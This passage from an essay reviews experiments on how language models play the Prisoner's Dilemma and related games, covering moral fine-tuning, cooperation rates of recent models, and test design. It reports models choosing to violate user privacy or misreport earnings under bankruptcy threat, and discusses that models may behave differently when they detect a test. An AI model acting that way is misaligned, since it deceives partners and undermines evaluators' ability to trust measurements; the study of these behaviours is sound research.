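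The researchers report that the retrained models later played much like the purely moral ones. But they found that every model with any selfish training broke the moral standards more than the two purely moral models did, so the selfish training still mattered after the switch.

They then tested all the models on four other games against a partner who moved at random. Two of the games were Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In the fourth, Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and none if their choices differ. They renamed cooperating "action3" and defecting "action4" to see whether the models had only memorised the original action names.

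The deontological model followed its norm closely, almost never defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. It mostly defected after the partner defected. But the norm refers only to the partner's last move, so the model could follow it in every game without using the payoffs. In Defective Coordination, the norm forbids a switch to the better equilibrium after the partner has cooperated.

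The move that raises the players' combined payoff depends on the game, so the utilitarian model needed to base its choice on the payoffs. Instead, it cooperated almost every time. The table shows the average combined payoff when the partner cooperates half the time.

| Game | Highest possible total | Average total from cooperating | Average total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 |
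| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a utilitarian from a player who always cooperates, and in that game the model chose the move that lowered the total payoff. The table also explains most of the model's other scores. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of the best possible total. The utilitarian model came closer to it in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but fell further short in the other three games. A player who cooperated without reading the payoff matrix would show the same pattern. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating was the best the model could do against a random partner, so its low score there is not a moral failing.

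### A principle or a habit?

When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" in the payoff matrix, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked less so. The models had kept choosing the names that training had rewarded, even though those names now had the opposite effects. A model that had learned a moral principle would have applied it to what the moves do, whatever their names.

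The success with new names is weaker evidence of a principle than it seems, because the lower number still stood for cooperation ("action3" meant cooperate and "action4" meant defect). The position of the payoffs also mattered. When the researchers reversed the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff matrix, the selfish model cooperated more than the moral ones. It kept choosing the action in the bottom left, where defection had been during training.

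Other tests changed how the game was described. The models behaved much as before when the payoffs were given in ordinary sentences. When the two actions were cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone, the models' choices became closer to random, although the moral models still leaned towards cooperating and the selfish one towards defecting.

The models carried their choices over even to prompts with no payoffs. When told only that they were playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4", most gave one of those names over 80% of the time. The deontological model strongly preferred "action3". The researchers suggest that it may have applied its values to anything described as a game, or that it may have learned to pick the first of two numbered options. The second explanation is simpler, because neither option helped or harmed anyone in these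 prompts.

Still, the deontological model had learned more than a preference for one word, because its answer depended on its partner's last move. This is a limited form of conditional cooperation. Its training did not require it to distinguish a move's moral meaning from its name and position, because the three always went together. The researchers reversed the names in a separate run of selfish training, and that model also learned to defect. A better test of the moral rewards would vary the names, positions and payoffs within a single run, so that a model could earn a high reward only by using the payoff matrix.

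### What if everyone did that?

Another moral rule is to judge an action by what would happen if everyone did it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applied this rule to language models in a game about sharing a natural resource. Instead of training the models to follow the rule, it added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount.

In *Homo moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull describe an agent whose utility function gives weight 1 − k to its own payoff and weight k to doing what would be right, judged by payoffs, if everyone else did the same. They show that such a mixture is evolutionarily stable when people cannot see each other's preferences. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets k differently, as the probability with which a person imagines each other person switching to her own strategy.

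Suppose *homo moralis* plays the standard matrix once, with a partner who cooperates with probability p. Her utilities are

cooperate: (1 − k) × 3p + k × 3

defect: (1 − k) × (1 + 3p) + k × 1.

Defecting scores 1 point more on the selfish part, whatever p is, and cooperating scores 2 more on the moral part, because mutual cooperation gives 3 points and mutual defection gives 1. Cooperating is better when 2k > 1 − k, or k > 1/3. Like Kuipers's agent, she cooperates above this threshold even with a partner she expects to defect. But unlike his fixed bonus, her threshold does not need resetting when the stakes rise.

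Greed and fear are each worth 1 point in this matrix, so the threshold does not depend on her partner's likely move. If greed and fear differed, the threshold would depend on p.

The same number appeared earlier as the discount factor needed for cooperation under Grim, because both cases involve the same comparison. If the partner is certain to cooperate, *homo moralis* compares R with (1 − k)T + kP. A selfish player facing Grim does the same with δ in place of k. P enters the first comparison because *homo moralis* asks what would happen if everyone defected, and the second because the selfish player expects her partner to defect in every later round if she defects now.

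### Teaching GPT-4o to be *homo moralis*

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to be purely self-interested and one to be *homo moralis* with k = 0.5. They used a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

Each version learned from 400 worked examples instead of rewards. Every example had different payoffs and showed, step by step, how to calculate the best strategy for that kind of agent. The calculations assumed that other players cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% when responding to cooperation and 11% when responding to defection. The researchers then tested the models with six sets of payoffs, 50 times each.

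| Model | Cooperated when moving first | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before this training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Unlike Gemma, the *homo moralis* version changed its play when there was a moral reason to. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, it answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for the other five sets of payoffs. This is the only set in the test for which 2R is less than T + S. If both players always cooperate, each gets 45. If both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, they average 50, since each is equally likely to get 10 as the first mover or 90 as the second. Both parts of the utility function therefore favour defecting on a cooperator. Training on 400 different payoff matrices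 probably helped, because no single answer was right for all of them.

The self-interested version did less well. With the same payoffs, it expected a second player to cooperate about half the time whatever it did first. By its own beliefs, cooperating was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50, but it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because their examples, selected to distinguish self-interest from other motives, included many cases where a selfish player should cooperate first. The model seems to have learned to cooperate first without learning the calculation that justifies it in those cases.

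The self-interested version also did not always act in its own interest in other games. In a trust game, where one player invests and the other can return part of the gain or keep it all, it returned a share 55% of the time, although keeping everything would always have earned it more. In an ultimatum game, where a player can accept or reject a proposed division, it rejected every offer of 15 points, even though rejecting left it with only 10.

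### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the two versions on questions about self-driving cars. All the models, including the original GPT-4o, answered that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Their answers differed more on which car they would buy if they were passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version's rating for willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 when travelling with a colleague, but 20 when travelling with a family member. The *homo moralis* version gave about 66 in both cases.

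Lu and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of Kantian preferences. But the original GPT-4o gave 71 and 66, so the extra training may have contributed little. The self-interested version also didn't answer selfishly when it rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at close to zero, although it was one of the passengers.

In the last test, pairs of agents acted as competing sellers and set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit is about 1.93. Each pair completed three runs under each of two prompts. The reported figures are averages over the last 20 rounds.

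| Pair of sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| *Homo moralis* version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Training changed how the *homo moralis* version set prices, but not in the way implied by the preferences it was meant to learn. Lu and colleagues describe its lower prices, which are good for customers, as consistent with Kantian reasoning. But a seller who asks what she would earn if her competitor charged the same price should prefer 1.93, where the two sellers together earn 67.5 instead of 44.6. Giving that question more weight should raise her price. To favour low prices, she would have to count the customers' interests, which the utility function leaves out.

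The researchers also report that their training made GPT-4o better at resisting attempts to get round its safety rules and less biased on a standard test, with little change in factual accuracy. Practice at careful calculation could explain these gains just as well as Kantian preferences could.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) applied training like Tennant's to three larger models, with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The largest, a bigger version of Gemma 2, cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so a penalty for defecting could have little effect on it.

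The training still affected the largest model's answers outside the game. Its accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong fell from 78% to 66.5% after training with points and a moral reward for its moves, but stayed almost the same after training on points alone. On 30 short stories about topics such as deception and sharing scarce resources, the morally trained model chose slightly more ethical actions than before. The 9-billion-parameter model instead scored slightly better on the questions and made slightly less ethical choices in the stories. Cooperation in the game therefore does not reliably predict moral judgement outside it, and making a model larger does not remove the problem.

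Training on written moral cases may carry over better to other written cases than training on the game does. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 difficult scenarios, with reasoning written from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based viewpoints. The training rewarded both the decision and the reasoning behind it. On scenarios the model had not seen, its choices moved closer to the utilitarian or deontological theory it had been taught. Moving from one written case to another is a smaller change than moving from a payoff matrix to a story about medicine, but written cases are also closer to the decisions people ask language models to make.

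Training that has nothing to do with games can also change how models play. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at three stages: after initial training on text, after learning to imitate example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In a three-player version of the donation game, with up to 40 past rounds visible, models cooperated about 54% of the time after the first stage, 13–16% after the second and 9–12% after the third.

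Some of this fall may reflect a better grasp of the incentives. In that game, the first-stage models cooperated at nearly the same rate however much the donation cost, while later-stage models cooperated somewhat less as its relative cost rose. But across six games, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty also lowered cooperation, by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between the second and third stages changed between one-shot and repeated play, so a model's answer to a single dilemma is a poor predictor of how it will treat a partner over many rounds.

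## How language models play the game

Most people who let a language model negotiate or shop for them use it as released, without extra training on games. To see how such a model plays, researchers describe the Prisoner's Dilemma in a prompt, ask for a move, add the outcome to the prompt and ask again. The model does not change between rounds, so it can respond to earlier moves only if the prompt lists them.

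### The bare game with early models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models that are now several generations old, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each match lasted ten rounds, as stated in the prompt. The moves had neutral names, F and J, and the payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0.

GPT-4 cooperated until its partner defected, then defected for the rest of the match, which looks like the Grim strategy. It did so even with a program that defected only in the first of ten rounds. The researchers describe GPT-4 as unforgiving. It still almost never returned to cooperation when they changed the order of the options, their names, the currency and the story around the game.

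With this partner, however, refusing to forgive also earns more. From the second round on, the program cooperates whatever GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 gets 10 points a round by defecting and 8 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the highest possible score. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating. Whether GPT-4 forgave therefore depended on what the researchers told it about its partner. How much of the game was left had no effect, since GPT-4 played the same way in the last round and when the chance of another round varied.

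In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had GPT-3.5 and two models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, play games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They also asked the models about the rules and the history of the game, such as what a player had done in round 5. Most accuracy scores were between 80% and 100%.

A model could understand the rules and still use the history badly. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually started cooperating again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The return to cooperation probably came from a failure to use a long prompt rather than from forgiveness.

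When given the ten-round history, Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less, but became much more cooperative once they cooperated about two thirds of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20–40% of rounds even with hostile opponents. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always cooperated too.

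Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as a typical human player. But the human figures come from experiments in which people played other people, who could reward cooperation. The models played random opponents, which can't reward it, so a model lost points each time it cooperated. Llama 3 came closest to self-interested play, yet it cooperated with the one opponent that always cooperated, which it could have exploited in every round.

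### Current models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers. The cooperation rates combine ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Pairs of letters, chosen at random for each match, stood for the moves. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt again included this number.

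| Model | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and then always defected, much like the program that beat tit for tat in Axelrod's first tournament by defecting on the last two moves. People in similar experiments cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, because it kept cooperating when nobody could punish it for stopping. That description may be too broad, because the model, like tit for tat, almost never cooperated with defectors. A player who valued cooperation unconditionally would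 have cooperated with them too.

Comparisons between these models need some care because the nine most advanced ones played only against fixed programs, once in each combination of game and program, while the sixteen cheaper ones also played each other. A model that reciprocates will defect more often if it meets more defectors, which could explain part of the 30-percentage-point gap between Claude's cheap and advanced versions. But large differences remain among models that faced the same kinds of opponent. Among the cheaper models, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

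A developer's earlier models are not a reliable guide to how its next one will play. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. A company that replaces a model with its successor could get an agent that treats business partners quite differently, even if the new model is better at everything else.

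The differences disappear in one-shot games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models four one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every model, large or small, defected throughout. The researchers had given the models selfish goals, so defection was the correct answer.

They then changed the situation in four ways: repeating the game, showing each player's record to new partners, offering a mediator, and allowing contracts. A mediator is a third party that announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates the choice to it. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. In the standard matrix, a player whose partner delegates to this mediator gets 3 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner does not delegate, delegating earns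 the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never scores lower by delegating than by defecting.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a player who exploits a cooperator has to give the victim 2 points, the exploiter ends up with 2 points instead of 4, and the victim with 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, while repetition worked much less well when partners varied. The models' written reasoning usually appealed at least partly to self-interest. These models were able to cooperate, but their instructions and incentives led them to defect in the one-shot games.

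Instructions can also affect play more than the choice of model does. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced when told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Two neutral strategies from Claude 4.6 always cooperated with each other, and two aggressive ones never did. With GPT-5.4 Mini, neutral pairs cooperated 88% of the time and aggressive pairs 0.6%. The instruction to be aggressive was less effective only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time.

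### Adding a moral story

Unlike the experiments above, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with prompts that made defection morally wrong. In three stories, the model played John, who deals with a business rival or partner called Kate.

In the privacy story, two companies each choose whether to train a language model on data that users have agreed to share or on private emails and chats. In the green production story, two makers of a household cleaner advertise it as environmentally safe but can secretly use a harmful formula. In the contract story, John and Kate have promised in writing to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. In these stories, cooperating means making the honest or harmless choice, so cooperation is also morally right, unlike in the story of the two robbers.

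Suppose 88 customers are available in a month. If both companies behave well, each gets 44. If only one cheats, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both cheat, journalists expose them and each gets 30. These numbers satisfy T > R > P > S, although if the companies took turns cheating, each would average as many customers as under steady cooperation.

Each story also had a public goods version, in which John chose how much to pay into a shared pool or how much of his earnings to report. John's partner was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the models that John would go bankrupt if his income fell below 20 in any month. These variations and a neutral version of each game made 32 combinations, which the researchers ran five times each. They gave the models no explicit goal, such as earning as much as possible.

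| Model | Cooperation in the neutral versions | Cooperation in the moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

In the public goods versions, the percentage is the share of the full amount that the model contributed. Every model cooperated more when the story included a moral reason to cooperate, but none did so consistently. The models that cooperated most in the stories also tended to cooperate most in the neutral versions, so part of the difference between models has little to do with ethics.

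Some averages combine extreme results. With a cooperating partner and no threat of bankruptcy, GPT-4o scored 40% for respecting privacy because it respected privacy every month in two of the five runs and violated it every month in the other three. Describing this as a moderate concern for privacy would be misleading.

#### The threat of bankruptcy

All the models cooperated less when they could go bankrupt, sometimes far less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperating partner, the threat of bankruptcy took o3-mini from keeping its promise in the contract story every month to never keeping it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from respecting privacy every month to doing so in fewer than 2% of months, and its cooperation rate in the green production story fell from 95% to 17%.

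A company that behaves well while its rival cheats keeps a quarter of the customers, so it goes bankrupt if there are fewer than 80 in total. If both behave well, each is safe if there are at least 40. The threat of bankruptcy made it more dangerous to be exploited but barely affected two honest companies. Claude's partner in these runs never cheated, but Claude could not be sure of that in advance. Claude's response looks more like fear than greed, as Leibo and colleagues use those words.

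#### The partner and the story

Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most to its partner, repeating the partner's last move about 76% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes did the opposite. Without the bankruptcy threat, it respected privacy in 40% of months when its partner always did and in 75% when its partner never did, possibly because journalists exposed the companies only when both violated privacy. GPT-4o could violate privacy indefinitely without a scandal if its partner respected it, but its first violation caused a scandal if its partner did not. In the contract story, which had no journalists, GPT-4o kept its promise every month with an honest partner and in only 7% of months with a dishonest one.

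Most models cooperated most in the contract story, less in the green production story and least in the privacy story. This order is surprising if wrongs are ranked by how many people they harm, because breaking the contract harms only Kate, while defecting in the other two stories harms the public. The researchers suggest that the relationship matters, since John and Kate are partners in the contract story and competitors in the others. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that cooperation rates differed between stories with identical payoffs and were often higher when the players were friends sharing something. The contract prompt also includes an explicit statement that John has signed a promise, while the privacy prompt includes the statement that private data "improves model performance". The models may therefore have responded to how plainly the duty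 was stated in each prompt.

To compare the factors, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict cooperation, then scrambled one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The type of game accounted for between 24% and 62% of the combined effect, depending on the language model. The contract story mattered more than the other two stories for every language model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the partner's behaviour mattered most, at 37%.

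### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma brought out less cooperation

All nine models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. The difference was clearest in the contract story. With an honest partner and no threat of bankruptcy, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always reported their earnings truthfully in the public goods game but never in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The payoffs cannot explain this. Suppose John and Kate each earn 44 in a month. John's income after pooling is then as follows.

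| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 44 | 44 |
| Only John reports zero | 66 | 66 |
| Only Kate reports zero | 22 | 22 |
| Both report zero | 30 | 44 |

If Kate is honest, John gains 22 by lying in either game. If she lies, he gains 8 by lying too in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 22 in the public goods game. A selfish John therefore has at least as much reason to lie in the public goods game. John and Kate also have no shared material interest in honesty there, because they earn 44 each whether both report truthfully or both report nothing. In a standard public goods game, the pool grows before the players share it, but in these three stories it doesn't. Yet the models cooperated more in the public goods game, even though it gave them less material reason to.

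One of the researchers' two explanations is that a model can contribute part of the money in the public goods game, which raises its average score. When they counted only full contributions, GPT-4o's score fell considerably, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Partial contributions also can't explain the contract results, in which three models went from complete dishonesty to complete honesty.

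Their other explanation is that the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt has to list both moves and their results, which may make defecting look like an acceptable choice. This explanation fits the contract story better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "Report zero earnings" is a numbered option, and the prompt explains what John gains from it. In the public goods game, the prompt gives John's earnings and asks what amount he reports. The obvious reply is the true figure. To lie, the model has to make up a different one.

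The list of four outcomes may also make it easier for a model to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and repeat the textbook answer. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, but a researcher could test them by giving the public goods prompt a numbered option to report zero. If honesty then fell sharply, the cause would be the list of options rather than recognition of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

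### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish others for breaking norms. Groups with more of them also earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models free-rode more in public goods games, keeping their own money while benefiting from what others paid in.

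The results from the moral stories partly support the idea that reasoning models cooperate less. The two least cooperative models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models. But the third reasoning model, o3-mini, cooperated about as often as Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, scored only 7 points higher than R1. Every model was also prompted to think step by step, so all of them did some reasoning before choosing.

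Later results give less support to the idea that reasoning itself causes selfishness. A good test is to compare one model with its reasoning mode on and off. Affonso did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both modes. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than whether the model used reasoning. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, all the models defected, with or without reasoning.

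Ordinary models may have caught up with reasoning models in these games because they now also write out arguments about payoffs. Or the early reasoning models may have differed from ordinary ones in other parts of their training. In either case, a reasoning model that defects in a one-shot game when told to play selfishly is not making a mistake.

### What a cooperation rate measures

A model might choose a move because it recalls the standard answer to a famous game, is influenced by the wording of the options in the prompt, recognises that it is being tested, or has a general tendency to treat others in a certain way. These causes can all produce the same score, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change something that affects only one of them.

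| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the textbook answer | The payoffs, so that a different move is best, while the format stays the same | The model still gives the old answer |
| Wording | The names, order and story, while the payoffs stay the same | The choice changes |
| Awareness of a test | The setting, by placing the same choice inside an ordinary task | The model behaves differently in the ordinary task |
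| A general disposition | All of these, along with the partners | The model keeps treating others in a similar way |

#### Recall

Researchers most often try to keep a model from recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving the moves neutral names, such as F and J. This is a weak precaution, because a model that has read thousands of pages about the game can recognise it from the four payoffs. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) go further in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by avoiding language that resembles the usual presentation of the game.

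Changing the payoffs is a stronger control. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* includes a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which each player does best by cooperating. GPT-4 cooperated every time, whichever story framed the game. A model that only repeated "defect" would have failed this test. The Gemma models that Tennant and colleagues trained failed a similar one by continuing to choose the same action name after its effect had changed.

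Recall is also a problem when researchers use models to stand in for people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour, but this match could partly reflect published results in their training data. The paper therefore also makes preregistered predictions for games with payoffs outside the range tested on people. Testing those predictions requires new human experiments.

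#### Wording

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 remained unforgiving when they changed the name, order and story. The moral stories, however, more than tripled GPT-4o's cooperation. The two results are compatible if models react more to what a story implies about right and wrong than to its surface details. People also reacted to a moral cue when researchers called the game the Community Game.

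The study that used moral stories did test whether paraphrasing mattered. Two of its prompts were each rewritten in three ways, and cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because in three of the four combinations of model and prompt, the original score was already 100% or below 2%, which left little room for random variation to show. The paraphrases also kept the story, options and payoffs, the features that had made the largest differences.

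The language of the prompt may also affect how a model plays. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with a testing tool called FAIRGAME, in which the results of standard games depended on the model, the language of the prompt and the personality assigned to the agent. A cooperation rate measured in English may therefore not hold for the same model in another language.

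#### Awareness of being tested

None of these experiments measured whether the models detected that they were being tested, although the prompts looked artificial. Real managers rarely receive a message that states exactly how many customers they will win under each combination of two choices. A model that detected the test might behave well because it was being evaluated, or defect because it treated the scenario as a puzzle, so the direction of the error is unknown.

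Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test would help only a little, because the question suggests the answer. It would be better to give an agent a long task, such as managing orders for a shop, in which the same choice comes up once without a list of payoffs. But the researcher then couldn't be sure that the agent saw the choice as a dilemma.

#### A default or a response

A model may cooperate reliably without responding to the situation. Huynh and colleagues tested this with a game in which six players each start with 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, or 20 per player, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left.

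If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, players who pay nothing keep 36 units on average, while players who each pay their share keep 20. Paying benefits the group only when the risk is above 50%. Yet four of the five models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk to protect against, behavior that Huynh and colleagues call a default.

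Several models correctly identified which choice had the higher average payoff as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Removing language from the original prompt about how the group "must" reach the target and how the loss would be a disaster made little difference. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. This suggests that, without a stated goal, the models had assumed they should help the group. The moral stories also left the goal unstated, so the models' scores on them may partly reflect what each model assumed its user wanted.

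*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) also tested separately whether models understood the payoffs and whether they were willing to help. An agent could either earn a reward for itself or pay to discover a danger facing another agent and warn it. In one test, the partners followed a script, and Malenfant varied how much of the benefit went to the agent that paid. Four leading models, including Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, identified the better-paying choice every time. When helping cost more than it returned to the helper, Fable 5 still helped 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 46% of the time, a difference that misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain.

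Fable 5's apparent willingness to sacrifice its own reward to protect a partner did not appear in the full version of the game, where its partner was another copy of the model and each had to find and pass on the warning. When helping reduced an agent's reward by 0.15, Fable 5 gave up this reward to help in only 6% of cases, although two agents that both helped successfully would have earned 0.50 each, compared with 0.35 each if both had looked after themselves.

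## What one-shot symmetric games leave out of moral decisions

Fable 5's willingness to help nearly vanished when the game became more complicated, so it matters what simple games leave out. Modeling a moral decision with the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix assumes that two players with equal power choose at the same time between two moves, know the payoffs, and affect nobody else. These assumptions fail when a doctor decides whether to tell a patient about a mistake. The patient depends on the doctor and not the other way round, the doctor could tell part of the truth, the patient can respond only afterwards and may never learn what was at stake, and the decision also affects the doctor's other patients.

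Even among the smallest possible games, symmetric ones are a minority. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) explains how game theorists count the games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 games. Ignoring the order of the rows and columns leaves 144, and ignoring which player is Row and which is Column leaves 78. This last step merges asymmetric games in pairs but leaves symmetric ones unchanged, so 12 of the 78 must be symmetric and 66 asymmetric.

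*TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for language models, points out that research nevertheless concentrates on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other symmetric games. Of the 144 games, 18 have no equilibrium without random choice, and none of those 18 is symmetric. In these games one player wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match, like a tax inspector and a tax evader. Considering only symmetric games therefore excludes whole kinds of conflict, although the count doesn't measure how often each game occurs in life.

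### Only one player at risk

In a trust game, one player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour that trust. The payoffs below come from the standard matrix.

| What happens | Truster's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The truster stays out | 1 | 1 |
| The truster trusts and the trustee honours it | 3 | 3 |
| The truster trusts and the trustee betrays it | 0 | 4 |

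A selfish trustee would betray the truster to get 4 rather than get 3 by honouring the trust. A truster who foresees this stays out, and both get 1 instead of 3. Hume's farmers face much the same problem. The outcome is as bad as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here each player has only one of the two motives for defecting. The truster has fear, since trusting risks a fall from 1 to 0, and the trustee has greed. Trusting is worthwhile for the truster if the chance that the trustee will honour it is above 1/3.

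The Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game differ more morally than they do in their payoffs. "Defecting" in the Prisoner's Dilemma covers both protecting oneself and taking advantage of someone else, whereas a truster who stays out of the trust game may be too cautious but has betrayed nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about cooperation, which people tend to see as generous or calculated in the first player and as fair in the second.

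Experiments with the trust game usually let the players choose how much money to give. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the truster starts with $100. If she passes on $50, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends up with $125 and he has $75. People generally give money in both roles, although a trustee who cared only about money would return nothing. Confusion is an unlikely explanation because the game is so simple. Conitzer and colleagues think that many people consider it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them.

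### People who cannot retaliate

A truster can at least decline to play. Suppose instead that a woman manages the money of her elderly father, who cannot check the accounts and has no move in the game. Each month she can manage the money honestly, which gives each of them a payoff of 3, or take some for herself, which gives her 4 and him 0.

The threat of Grim could restrain a selfish player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the father can't retaliate. If δ is again the chance of another round, honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ) to his daughter and theft is worth 4/(1 − δ), so she gains more from theft however long the arrangement lasts. Infants, animals and people not yet born can't retaliate either. Reciprocity protects only those who can give something back or take something away, a limit that Gauthier's theory also faced.

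Such people need another kind of protection. Neighbours or courts can punish the daughter on her father's behalf, if they find out. Or she may have a motive that does not depend on what he can do, as Tennant's utilitarian learners did. With these payoffs, a utilitarian would manage the money honestly because that gives a total of 6 rather than 4. A tournament between equals cannot show why this motive matters, because there it mainly makes a player easy to exploit.

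### Bosses and kings

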